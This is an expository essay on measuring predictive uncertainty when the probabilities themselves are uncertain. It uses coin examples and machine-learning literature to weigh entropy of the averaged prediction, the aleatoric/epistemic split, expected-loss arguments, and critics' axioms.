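# Is Shannon Entropy the Right Measure of Total Predictive Uncertainty When the Probabilities Are Themselves Uncertain?

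## Two levels of probability and the entropy of the average

Predictive uncertainty is uncertainty about an unseen outcome, such as whether a coin will land heads, whether a scan shows a tumour, or which digit is written on a form. Forecasters usually express it in probabilities, but they are often unsure which probabilities are right, because data are scarce or several models fit the data about equally well. A single number for the total uncertainty helps, for example, in deciding which outputs of a medical classifier a doctor should check. Most machine-learning researchers use the Shannon entropy of the averaged prediction, which comes from information theory. Since 2022, some of them have argued that it is the wrong measure.

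A forecaster is asked to predict a single toss of each of three coins. The first is a fair coin, which has been tossed many thousands of times, so the forecaster knows that its probability of heads is 1/2. The second is an unknown coin, for which the forecaster considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. The third is a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, and the forecaster considers both cases equally likely. The forecaster therefore gives heads a probability of 1/2 for all three coins. The argument is about whether the forecaster is equally uncertain about each toss.

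### First-level and second-level distributions

A first-level distribution, written θ, assigns a probability to every outcome. When the outcome is yes or no (a Bernoulli variable), the probability of yes fixes the probability of no, so θ is a single number between 0 and 1. With K possible outcomes, θ is a list of K non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The set of all such lists is called the probability simplex. It is the interval from 0 to 1 for two outcomes, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner represents certainty about one outcome, and the centre represents equal probabilities for all outcomes.

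A second-level distribution Q is a probability distribution over the simplex. It expresses how likely the forecaster thinks it is that each candidate θ is correct. For the fair coin, Q puts all its mass on θ = 1/2. For the unknown coin, Q spreads its mass evenly over [0, 1], and for the trick coin it puts half its mass on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1.

With yes/no outcomes, the usual second-level distributions are Beta distributions. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a+b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it describes the unknown coin. The Beta family is popular partly because it is easy to update after each toss: a head adds 1 to a, and a tail adds 1 to b. Someone who starts with the unknown coin and sees nine heads and nine tails ends up with Beta(10, 10). When a = b, the distribution is symmetric around 1/2. As a and b grow together, it narrows towards the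 fair coin. As they shrink together towards 0, its mass piles up at the two ends of the interval, and the limit is the trick coin. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes.

To predict the next outcome, a forecaster averages the candidate distributions, weighting each by its probability under Q:

θ̄ = E_Q[θ]

This is the averaged prediction, which Bayesian statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it as the distribution of an outcome generated in two steps, where θ is drawn from Q and the outcome is then drawn from that θ. The trick coin's uncertainty comes entirely from the first step, since θ determines how it lands, while the fair coin's comes entirely from the second, since its θ is always 1/2. The averaged prediction is 1/2 for both coins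 because averaging discards the information about which step the uncertainty came from.

### Entropy in bits, and how it splits

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is under a given distribution. Take an outcome with probability p and call −log₂ p its surprise. An outcome that was certain has a surprise of 0 bits; one with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits. Entropy is the average surprise:

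H(θ) = −Σ θ_k log₂ θ_k

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and an outcome of probability 0 contributes nothing. For a yes/no outcome this comes to −θ log₂ θ − (1−θ) log₂(1−θ). It is 0 when θ is 0 or 1, reaches its maximum of 1 bit at θ = 1/2, and falls off slowly on either side: at θ = 0.8 it is still 0.722 bits, and at θ = 0.9 it is 0.469. With K outcomes the maximum is log₂ K, when all of them are equally likely.

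A forecaster with a second-level distribution can apply this formula in two ways. They can average the candidates and then take the entropy, which gives H(θ̄), the entropy of the average. Or they can take the entropy of each candidate and then average the results, which gives E_Q[H(θ)], the expected entropy. The two generally differ, and a short calculation gives the gap between them.

The calculation needs a measure of how far a candidate θ lies from the averaged prediction. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(θ‖θ̄) = Σ θ_k log₂(θ_k/θ̄_k), which is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are the same. Adding it to the entropy of θ cancels the terms in log₂ θ_k and leaves

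H(θ) + D(θ‖θ̄) = −Σ θ_k log₂ θ̄_k

Now average both sides under Q. On the right, θ_k appears only as a multiplier, so its average is simply θ̄_k, and the right-hand side becomes −Σ θ̄_k log₂ θ̄_k, the entropy of the average. Hence

H(θ̄) = E_Q[H(θ)] + E_Q[D(θ‖θ̄)]

The last term is the mutual information between θ and the outcome, so the entropy of the average equals the expected entropy plus the mutual information. Because mutual information is symmetric, it measures how much, on average, learning θ would reduce the entropy of the outcome and also how much seeing the outcome would reduce uncertainty about θ.

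The fair coin has only one candidate, with an entropy of 1 bit and no distance from the average. The trick coin has two candidates, each with zero entropy and each log₂(1/(1/2)) = 1 bit from the average. For the unknown coin, we find the average entropy by integrating over θ from 0 to 1. The heads term, −θ ln θ, contributes 1/4, and the tails term contributes another 1/4. Dividing the total of 1/2 by ln 2 converts it to 0.721 bits. The mutual information is the remaining 0.279 bits.

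| Coin | Second-level distribution | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | all mass on θ = 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown | uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 bit | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Trick | half on θ = 0, half on θ = 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |

Q spreads out more in each successive row of the table, while its mean stays at 1/2. This kind of change is called a mean-preserving spread. It can lower the expected entropy and raise the mutual information, but it cannot change their sum, because the sum depends on Q only through the mean. Any second-level distribution with a mean of 1/2, whatever its shape, has an entropy of the average of exactly 1 bit.

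### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually read the two parts of the sum as two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain if the forecaster knew the true first-level distribution. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that distribution. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain the distinction with coin flips. A model trained on flips of a fair coin can do no better than even odds, however many flips it sees, so its uncertainty is aleatoric. When a model has seen too little data to determine its parameters, the uncertainty is epistemic, and more data would reduce it.

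The usual practice is to measure aleatoric uncertainty by the expected entropy and epistemic uncertainty by the mutual information. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) explain the reasoning for the first measure in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Fixing a particular θ removes the epistemic part, so H(θ) is a natural measure of what is left, and because the right θ is unknown, H(θ) is averaged over Q. By these measures, the forecaster's uncertainty is wholly aleatoric for the fair coin, wholly epistemic for the trick coin, and some of each for the unknown coin. But the unknown coin's expected entropy of 0.721 bits is an average over the candidates, and its true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

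The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on how one describes the situation. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the class of models and the inputs they use. For example, a physicist who includes the speed and spin of a fair coin's toss among the inputs might hold that θ is either 0 or 1 on every throw, and that the forecaster cannot tell which. Under that description, the fair coin has the same second-level distribution as the trick coin, and its 1 bit in the table moves from aleatoric to epistemic while the total stays the same.

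### Where second-level distributions come from

With coins, we can write Q down directly. A classifier that sorts images into cats and dogs needs a procedure to produce a second-level distribution for each image. In *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) survey the main procedures.

The Bayesian route starts with a probability distribution over the model's parameters and updates it on the training data to get the posterior. For a given image, each setting of the parameters yields a first-level distribution, so the posterior induces a second-level distribution Q over predictions. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a deep neural network, so practitioners approximate it. Dropout is one approximation that takes little compute. It switches off a random selection of the network's units, records the prediction, and repeats this many times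 with a new selection each time. The distribution of the recorded predictions approximates Q.

A second approach, the deep ensemble, trains several networks separately from different random starting points and treats their predictions as draws from Q. Deep ensembles are not Bayesian in origin, but Hofman and colleagues report that researchers typically interpret the members as samples from a posterior, and that the method remains the standard baseline. Suppose five networks put the probability of "cat" for some image at 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the entropy of the average is 1 bit. The mean of their five separate entropies is 0.676 bits, and the mutual information is the difference, 0.324 bits. Training takes a lot of computation, and Wimmer and colleagues note that ensembles in practice rarely have more than five to ten members. They expect such a small sample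 of the second-level distribution to harm the estimate of the epistemic part most.

Networks can also output a second-level distribution directly. In evidential deep learning, a network returns in a single pass the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. Larger parameters represent stronger evidence.

All of these procedures produce the same kind of object, Q, so the rest of the discussion can mostly take Q as given. Whether a particular network's Q is trustworthy is a separate question from how to summarise it, though experiments on real classifiers inevitably test both at once.

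### How the entropy of the average became the standard

The identity is textbook information theory. Its use in machine learning owes much to work on active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled, a problem that had little to do with measuring total uncertainty. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted the examples that would teach the learner most about its parameters, so they looked for the input whose label would bring the largest expected drop in the entropy of the posterior. This aim goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley in the 1950s.

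Computing that drop directly is hard. There may be thousands of parameters, or infinitely many in the models Houlsby and colleagues had in mind, and the learner would have to update its posterior for every possible label of every candidate input. They avoided this by using the symmetry of mutual information. The expected drop in uncertainty about the parameters equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the label from learning the parameters, which is the entropy of the average minus the expected entropy. For a yes/no label, both terms involve only the entropies of coin flips. The method selects inputs on which the averaged prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident, contradictory predictions, hence the name Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement.

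A learner who could toss one of the three coins to find out about its θ would rank them by the last column of the table. One toss of the trick coin reveals everything about its θ, one toss of the unknown coin gives 0.279 bits of information, and a toss of the fair coin gives none. The entropy of the average is the same for all three coins, so it can't rank them. Houlsby and colleagues made the same criticism of maximum entropy sampling, an older method that uses the first term alone. On classification tasks, it keeps selecting points in noisy regions, where further labels teach little. They used the entropy of the average as the first term in a subtraction and did not propose it as a measure of anything the learner should care about in its own right.

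Yarin Gal took both quantities over into deep learning in 2016, using dropout to estimate them. The label "total uncertainty" appears soon afterwards. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, start from the predictive distribution of a Bayesian network, quantify its total uncertainty by its entropy, assign the expected entropy to the aleatoric part, and obtain the epistemic part by subtraction. They introduce the first of these steps in a sentence and do not argue for it. (In the same section they offer a parallel version with variance in place of entropy, so they evidently did not regard entropy as the only option.)

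Their experiments tested whether the subtraction helps a learner choose data. In three small active-learning problems, they compared a learner that chose data by mutual information with one that chose by the entropy of the average, and scored both by the log-likelihood of fresh data after 150 rounds, where higher is better. The mutual-information learner scored −1.79 against −1.92 on a problem whose noise varied from place to place, and 1.18 against 0.57 on a simulated system with very irregular dynamics. On the third problem, where the two quantities rise and fall together, the scores were almost the same. This is decent evidence that separating the parts of the uncertainty helps, but the experiments didn't test whether the sum of those parts is the right measure of total uncertainty.

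Smith and Gal, who helped popularize the decomposition, had reservations about the entropy of the average for a similar reason. They wanted to detect adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. An unaltered but ambiguous image, such as a handwritten figure that could be a 1 or a 7, also has high predictive entropy and would be wrongly flagged. They objected that the measure mixes two kinds of uncertainty, but they did not question whether it measures their total correctly.

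The usage has nevertheless persisted. In 2023, Sale and colleagues called the entropy-based measures the de facto standard, even as they proposed a replacement. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the entropy of the average as the most direct measure of total predictive uncertainty for classification. In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues still report the decomposition as standard practice, while noting the criticism. It is also used well beyond image recognition. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), for instance, adopts Depeweg and colleagues' definitions for language tasks on which human annotators disagree. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) is worded more carefully than most, describing the entropy of the average as a measure of total uncertainty "about the outcome Y".

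That qualification matters because a forecaster facing the unknown coin is uncertain about both the next toss and θ. "Total uncertainty" might mean all of the uncertainty about the toss, whatever its source, or the uncertainty about both the toss and θ. Wimmer and colleagues, whose criticism opened the present debate, concede that the uncertainty about the outcome may well be the same for the unknown coin and the trick coin, but they find it odd that a measure of total uncertainty should give both coins the same value. In a related dispute in decision theory, the strict Bayesian view is that two situations with the same probabilities and the same stakes call for the same decision. Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1988), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, argue that some such pairs justify different decisions.

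A measure of total uncertainty assigns a number to each second-level distribution Q. The entropy of the average depends only on the mean of Q, so it gives the same value to distributions with the same mean. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) defends this feature and points out that the differences between such distributions still show up in how the total divides. The disagreement is therefore only about whether a measure of total uncertainty should give the three coins the same value.

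## The case for entropy: uncertainty about the next outcome

The case for giving all three coins the same value starts from what a forecaster stands to lose on the next toss. It has four premises.

1. Total predictive uncertainty is uncertainty about the outcome, Y.
2. The amount of that uncertainty is the loss the forecaster expects from the best available forecast.
3. Expected loss is linear in the probabilities, so it depends on Q only through the averaged prediction.
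4. The loss is log loss, and the lowest expected log loss is the Shannon entropy.

### Uncertainty as expected loss

Suppose a gambler can bet at even money that the tenth roll of a possibly loaded die will be a two. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, an essay written in the 1980s, points out that the gambler's winnings depend on whether the tenth roll is a two, not on how often the die would show a two in the long run. The loading matters to the gambler only as evidence about that roll. Similarly, a patient wants to know whether the scan shows a tumour, and the true probability of a tumour among similar scans matters only as evidence about that. This is the reasoning behind the first premise. Under that premise, the forecaster's uncertainty about θ counts only so far as it affects the prediction of Y.

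Decision theory offers a way to measure uncertainty. A forecaster chooses an action a, which might be a guess, a bet, a treatment or a probability forecast, and suffers a loss ℓ(a, y) when the outcome y occurs. The measure of uncertainty is the lowest expected loss the forecaster can achieve by choosing an action before the outcome is known. A forecaster who is certain of the outcome can choose the action that suits it and expects to lose nothing. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) similarly measure the uncertainty of a belief by how much worse off it leaves a decision-maker than someone who knows everything.

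The forecaster's beliefs have two levels, so the expected loss has to be averaged twice. Fix an action a. If the true first-level distribution is θ, the expected loss is Σ θ_k ℓ(a, k). The forecaster does not know θ and so averages this sum under Q:

E_Q[Σ θ_k ℓ(a, k)] = Σ E_Q[θ_k] ℓ(a, k) = Σ θ̄_k ℓ(a, k)

The loss ℓ(a, k) comes outside the average because the forecaster has to choose a without knowing θ. The right-hand side then depends on Q only through the averaged prediction. If two second-level distributions have the same mean, every action therefore has the same expected loss under both, so the best action and its expected loss are also the same.

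Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove the result more generally, for infinite sets of outcomes and for forecasters who choose their actions at random. They describe the situation as a game against Nature. If Nature picks a distribution at random and then draws the outcome from it, we can replace the random distribution with its mean without making any action better or worse.

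### Betting on one toss

Suppose a ticket pays £10 if the next toss lands heads. For the fair coin, it is worth £5. For the trick coin, it is worth £10 if the coin has two heads and nothing if it has two tails, which averages to £5. For the unknown coin, it is worth £10 × θ, which also averages to £5 because the average of θ is 1/2.

A forecaster who calls heads with probability r and tails otherwise is correct with probability rθ + (1−r)(1−θ). The average of this probability under Q is r/2 + (1−r)/2 = 1/2 for every r. So no strategy for calling a single toss does better on one of the three coins than on another.

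Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, another paper from the 1980s, draws the same conclusion about a coin minted in a gambler's basement. Someone who has to bet on its next toss, and has no idea which way it might be biased, can only take the expected value and bet as though the coin were fair. Pearl adds that on a single event, nobody could tell from the bets whether a person believed in a two-level lottery or in the equivalent one-level lottery. (He does think that people are right to feel less sure about the suspect coin. He locates the difference in how far their probability would move if they learned more about the coin's history.)

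Kyburg notes that a forecaster whose probability for heads differed from the average could also be exploited. Someone who gives the trick coin an even chance of being two-headed but puts the probability of heads at 0.4 would sell a £10 ticket on heads for £4 and buy a £10 ticket on "the coin has two heads" for £5. The two tickets pay out in the same circumstances, so whoever takes the other side of both trades gains £1 for certain.

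These results apply to a single toss of a coin that the forecaster cannot examine first. If the forecaster can inspect the coin or toss it repeatedly, much about Q matters besides its mean. Defenders of entropy can accept this because their claim is only about the next outcome.

### Why log loss gives Shannon entropy

The argument so far holds for any loss function. Under log loss, the forecaster announces a probability for every outcome, and the loss is −log₂ of the probability announced for the outcome that occurs. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.152 bits if the coin lands heads and 3.322 bits if it lands tails.

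If the forecaster announces a distribution q, the expected log loss is −Σ θ̄_k log₂ q_k. This equals H(θ̄) + D(θ̄‖q), by the same cancellation that split the entropy of the average into two parts. The loss is lowest when q = θ̄, so the best forecast is the averaged prediction, and its expected loss is the entropy of the average. For each of the three coins, the best forecast is 1/2, with an expected loss of 1 bit. A forecast of 0.9 has an expected loss of 1.737 bits for each coin.

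Log loss has a concrete meaning in data compression. A code assigns a string of bits to each outcome, so that no string is the beginning of another. Frequent outcomes should get short strings. With four outcomes of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the best lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the average length is 1.75 bits, which is also the entropy. Grünwald and Dawid explain that choosing a code amounts to choosing a probability forecast. A string of length κ corresponds to a probability of 2^(−κ), so its length is the log loss. Suppose a mint makes only trick coins, each equally likely to have two heads or two tails, and a clerk tosses a million of them once each and records the results. The record is statistically indistinguishable from a million tosses of a fair coin, and on average no code can store it in fewer than a million bits. If the clerk instead tossed a single trick coin a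 million times, one bit would be enough to store the results.

Entropy can also be interpreted through gambling. Suppose a bettor divides all their capital between heads and tails, and the winning stake is doubled. If q is the fraction placed on the side that comes up, the bettor ends up with 2q times the original capital. The logarithm of 2q is 1 minus the log loss, so the bettor's best expected growth is 1 bit minus the entropy of the average. This growth is zero for each of the three coins.

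The same reasoning gives a meaning to the two parts of the total. A forecaster who is told the true θ before each forecast will announce θ and have an expected log loss of H(θ). Averaged over θ, this loss is the expected entropy. The mutual information is, as Sale and colleagues put it, the expected reduction in log loss from knowing θ. But the forecaster has to announce a probability before learning θ, and at that point the expected log loss is the same for all three coins.

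### Shannon's conditions and the grouping rule

When Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948, he supported it with a different kind of argument. He listed three properties that a measure of uncertainty should have and showed that only one formula has them all. The measure should change continuously with the probabilities. When all outcomes are equally likely, it should increase with their number. And if we break a choice into two successive choices, the total uncertainty should equal the uncertainty of the first plus the average uncertainty of the second, a property now called the grouping rule.

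Shannon's example has three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. We can pick among them directly, or first toss a fair coin to decide between the first outcome and the other two, and then, if necessary, choose between those two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The coin contributes 1 bit. The second choice has an entropy of 0.918 bits but is needed only half the time, so it contributes 0.459. The sum, 1.459 bits, is the entropy of the original three probabilities. The only functions that meet all three conditions are −Σ p_k log p_k and its positive multiples, and the multiple only sets the unit.

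This theorem is a strong reason to prefer Shannon's formula to other functions of a probability distribution, at least for anyone who finds the grouping rule compelling. It doesn't settle how to treat uncertain probabilities, because Shannon assumed that the probabilities were known and that nothing else was known about the outcome. We must decide which distribution to use before we can apply the theorem to a coin whose bias is uncertain.

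The grouping rule might seem to answer that question. A toss of an uncertain coin already has two stages, since Nature first draws θ and then draws Y. Applying the rule gives

H(θ, Y) = H(θ) + E_Q[H(Y | θ)]

This is the entropy of the pair, θ and Y together, and it is generally larger than the entropy of Y. Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one with a 0.8 probability of heads and the other with 0.2, and we draw one at random and toss it. The choice of coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the toss that follows has an expected entropy of 0.722 bits, so the pair has an entropy of 1.722 bits. The entropy of Y is only 1 bit, because the overall probability of heads is 1/2. The pair has four possible results, since heads from one coin and heads from the other count as different, but someone who cares only about heads or tails would merge them. The difference of 0.722 bits is the uncertainty that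 remains about which coin we drew after we see the toss.

For the trick coin, the two quantities are both 1 bit, since the toss reveals which coin it was. For the unknown coin, they differ greatly. If θ can take only 100 equally spaced values, the entropy of the pair is about 7.4 bits. With 1,000 values it is about 10.7 bits, and it grows without limit as the spacing shrinks. A version of entropy for continuous quantities stays finite, but Grünwald and Dawid point out that its value depends on the base measure, the reference scale for the density. The entropy of the pair is therefore a poor measure of total uncertainty, even for someone who wants uncertainty about θ to count, because almost all of it may concern distinctions between values of θ that make no practical difference to the toss.

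Shannon wrote that his theory did not need the theorem and that the real justification of entropy would lie in its consequences. That fits well with the argument from expected loss, in which the quantity to be measured is one of those consequences, the length of the best code.

### Every loss has its own entropy

A forecaster who does not pay log loss need not measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy. For any loss, we can define

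h(θ̄) = min over a of Σ θ̄_k ℓ(a, k)

Grünwald and Dawid call this the generalized entropy of the loss. The statistician Morris DeGroot had already proposed a general class of such uncertainty functions in 1962.

A medical example shows how much Shannon entropy can differ from h(p), the expected loss of the best decision. Suppose that missing a tumour has a loss of 10, an unnecessary biopsy has a loss of 1, and the right decision has no loss. If the probability of a tumour is p, the expected loss is 10p without a biopsy and 1 − p with one. The doctor chooses the option with the lower expected loss, so h(p) is the smaller of the two. It peaks at 0.91, when p = 1/11. At p = 1/2 it is only 0.5, because the doctor will do the biopsy. Shannon entropy ranks these two cases the other way round, with 0.44 bits at 1/11 and 1 bit at 1/2. A hospital that used it to select scans for a second opinion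 would put the case with the lower expected loss first.

These functions are all concave. With a yes/no outcome, the expected loss of each action is a straight line when plotted against p. The generalized entropy follows whichever line is lowest, so its graph never falls below the straight line between two of its points. Therefore h(θ̄) is at least as large as the average of h(θ) under Q. The difference is how much learning θ before acting would reduce the forecaster's expected loss, so every loss has its own counterpart of mutual information.

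Conversely, any smooth concave curve is the generalized entropy of a proper loss, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when forecasters report their real beliefs. When a forecaster reports a probability q, we draw the tangent to the curve at q. The loss is the tangent's height at p = 1 if the outcome is yes and at p = 0 if it is no. A forecaster who believes the probability is p therefore expects a loss equal to the tangent's height at p. The tangent never falls below the curve and touches it at q, so the expected loss is lowest when q = p, where it equals the height of the curve. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* credits the general representation of proper losses by such curves to Leonard Savage's 1971 work. The generalized entropy of squared loss is a variance, and that of counting errors is the probability that the best guess is wrong.

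The first three premises imply that total uncertainty is a function of the averaged prediction. That function is Shannon entropy only if we also accept the fourth premise, log loss. Someone with a specific decision to make may have good reason to choose another loss, but it would still assign the three coins the same total uncertainty, because their averaged predictions are the same.

### What the number can and cannot tell a user

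Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) give the most explicit recent defence of this approach in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They define the uncertainty in a set of beliefs as the expected loss of acting optimally on them. They argue that the choice of an uncertainty measure is less arbitrary than researchers have treated it, because the measure follows once a decision-maker has specified the loss, and that people facing different decisions should not expect to share a measure. They admit that the loss can be hard to specify in practice. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* builds on their work and goes further, arguing that uncertainty measures are consequences of modelling choices and need no axioms of their own.

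Bickford Smith and colleagues also stress that the number is subjective, because the forecaster computes the expected loss from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose a network's Q puts all its mass on a 0.99 probability of heads for a coin that is actually fair. The entropy of its prediction is 0.08 bits, but its real expected log loss is 3.33 bits, about forty times as much. They show that, under certain assumptions, a model's uncertainty is the best estimate of its actual loss given the model's beliefs, but nothing guarantees that the estimate is accurate. Uncertainty alone, they warn, is "not a reliable indicator of whether we can trust a model", and judging that requires comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes.

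This is a serious limitation, but it is hardly a reason to prefer another summary of Q. A measure that used the whole second-level distribution would be just as wrong about the overconfident network, because that network's Q has no spread.

The same paper is much more critical of the usual reading of the two parts than of the total. Ideally, it argues, the reducible part would be the drop in uncertainty after unlimited new data, but mutual information only estimates that drop. For the unknown coin the estimate is 0.279 bits, whereas unlimited tosses will remove the entire bit if the coin has two heads and nothing if it is fair. In simulations with simple models that could update exactly, the estimate was often far off when data were scarce. Yet in the paper's active-learning experiments, choosing data by mutual information worked better than choosing by the entropy of the average, even though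 the latter tended to be closer to the long-run drop. The paper suggests that mutual information is useful because it tracks how much the next observation will reveal about the parameters, which would mean that Houlsby and colleagues were using it for the right purpose.

### Which premise the critics reject

Some critics doubt that the forecaster will use the best available forecast. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that the standard measure uses the averaged prediction as if it were the true distribution. The average may not match any candidate in Q, and for the trick coin it matches none. They rewrite the entropy of the average as the expected value of −Σ θ_k log₂ θ̄_k, and interpret θ as a model selected for making predictions and θ̄ as a stand-in for the truth.

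The formula can also be read with θ as the truth and θ̄ as the forecast. The expected-loss argument uses this reading, in which the truth varies under Q and the average need not be true. So the objection fails as a criticism of the derivation, but it raises a practical point. A later paper, *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes three predictors: a single chosen model, the average, and a model drawn afresh from Q for each prediction. It notes that using a single chosen model is standard in machine learning. The five networks in the earlier example gave "cat" probabilities from 0.9 down to 0.1. A user who relies only on the first, while believing the average of 0.5, should expect a log loss of 1.737 bits instead of 1 bit. If the predictor is drawn at random, the expected log loss depends on the whole of Q.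 For the trick coin it is infinite, because half the time the predictor is certain of the wrong side. A defender of entropy can answer that the extra loss comes from a poor forecast, and that a user who has all five networks could avoid it by averaging them. This seems right if total uncertainty is meant to describe the forecaster's situation, but the critics' version is more relevant if it is meant to describe the risk of a particular system already in use.

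Other critics accept the algebra but reject the rule of minimising expected loss under a single Q, which makes decisions depend on the average alone. Many people would rather bet on the fair coin than on the unknown one, and Gärdenfors and Sahlin, among others, think this preference can be reasonable. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) raises a related doubt about whether a forecaster who is unsure of the first-level distribution has any reason to be certain of the second-level distribution, Q. A small error in Q can change a decision just as a small error in θ can. A forecaster who can't settle on one Q has no single average to put into the formula, so the argument from expected loss does not apply.

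Wimmer and colleagues reject the premise that total uncertainty is uncertainty about Y. Their position is a little awkward, because they begin their paper by defining predictive uncertainty as the learner's uncertainty about the outcome. They also remark that they use mutual information to quantify uncertainty about Y, whereas Houlsby and colleagues used it for uncertainty about θ. Under that definition, we should expect the three coins to have equal values. Their complaint makes sense only if ignorance of θ adds to the total even when it leaves the probability of the next outcome unchanged.

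## The objection that different states of knowledge get the same number

Wimmer and colleagues want ignorance of θ to count towards the total, and they support this with a list of conditions that measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should satisfy. Shannon derived a single formula from his three conditions. Wimmer and colleagues don't derive a formula from theirs, but use them to test the entropy of the average, the expected entropy and the mutual information, and they report several failures.

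### The six conditions

In plain words, the conditions are:

- A0: None of the three measures is ever negative.
- A1: Epistemic uncertainty is zero when Q puts all its mass on one θ.
- A2: Epistemic and total uncertainty are both at their highest when Q is uniform.
- A3: A mean-preserving spread of Q never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty (weak version), or always raises them (strict version).
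- A4: Moving Q towards the centre of the simplex without changing its shape never lowers aleatoric or total uncertainty (weak version), or always raises them (strict version).
- A5: Moving Q in any direction without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty as it was.

A "mean-preserving spread" of Q, the term used in A3, is the distribution that results from drawing θ from Q and adding a random amount whose average is zero for every value of θ. It has the same mean as Q but is more scattered. For example, a forecaster who was sure a coin was fair might learn that it came from a batch in which half the coins land heads with probability 0.4 and half with probability 0.6.

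If a Q that is uniform from 0.45 to 0.85 is shifted down to cover 0.3 to 0.7, its mean moves from 0.65 to 0.5, the centre of the scale. Under A4, aleatoric and total uncertainty should not fall, and under A5, epistemic uncertainty should stay the same. Neither condition applies to the unknown coin or the trick coin, because their distributions already reach both ends of the scale and can't be shifted.

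### Three Bernoulli examples

The main objection to the standard measure is Proposition 1 of the paper, that the entropy of the average violates the strict version of A3. The strict version requires a mean-preserving spread to increase the measure, but such a spread cannot change the entropy of the average. The weak version still holds, because it requires only that the measure not decrease.

Wimmer and colleagues illustrate the problem with the unknown coin, the trick coin and a Q that is uniform from 0.45 to 0.85. They accept that the two coins tie as far as Y is concerned, but find it counter-intuitive that a learner who supposedly knows nothing should get the same total as one with "substantial knowledge about the ground-truth distribution". The third distribution has a mean of 0.65, so its total is 0.934 bits, less than the trick coin's. They find this strange too, because a learner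 who knows only that θ is between 0.45 and 0.85 is arguably less well informed than one who has narrowed it down to two values. They attribute the unknown coin's maximum total to its mean of 0.5 rather than to the learner's ignorance.

The diagnosis is correct, except for their claim that any Q that is not symmetric around 1/2 has a lower total. The total depends only on the mean. Suppose θ is 0.25 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. This Q is not symmetric, but its mean is 1/2, so its entropy of the average is 1 bit, the maximum. The error affects none of their examples, because Beta distributions and uniform intervals have a mean of 1/2 exactly when they are symmetric around 1/2. If anything, they understate their case, since more states of knowledge share the maximum than they supposed.

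The comparison between the interval and the trick coin is less persuasive than the one between the unknown coin and the trick coin. Someone who believes that θ lies between 0.45 and 0.85 can call heads and expect to be right 65% of the time, while nobody can expect to do better than 50% on the trick coin. The interval should therefore get the lower entropy as a measure of uncertainty about the next toss. The example counts against entropy only if knowledge of θ matters for its own sake, and in that case we need to define what it means to know more about θ.

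One could measure a forecaster's knowledge of θ by the number of candidate values that remain open or by how far apart they are. Specifying θ to two decimal places takes 1 bit for the trick coin, which has two candidates, and about 5.4 bits for the interval, which has 41. But the trick coin's candidates lie at opposite ends of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the interval's standard deviation is only 0.115. The trick coin's forecaster is therefore better informed by the first measure and worse informed by the second. Wimmer and colleagues are evidently using the number of candidates when they credit that forecaster with substantial knowledge, but their own condition A3 is based on distance.

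### Why A2 and strict A3 contradict each other

This ambiguity makes two of the conditions incompatible. If we toss the unknown coin once and replace it with a coin that has the resulting face on both sides, we draw θ uniformly from 0 to 1 and then change it to 1 with probability θ or to 0 with probability 1 − θ. A starting value of 0.3, for example, becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, which averages to 0.3. The same holds for every other starting value, so the change is a mean-preserving spread. The overall chance of ending at 1 is the average starting value, 1/2, so the new second-level distribution is exactly that of the trick coin.

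Strict A3 requires the trick coin to have more total uncertainty than the unknown coin, but A2 requires that nothing have more than the unknown coin, so no measure can satisfy both conditions. The same argument applies to epistemic uncertainty, because both conditions cover it too. The argument extends to more than two outcomes if we replace each θ, with probability θ_k, by certainty about outcome k. This turns the uniform Q into an even mixture of the corners of the simplex.

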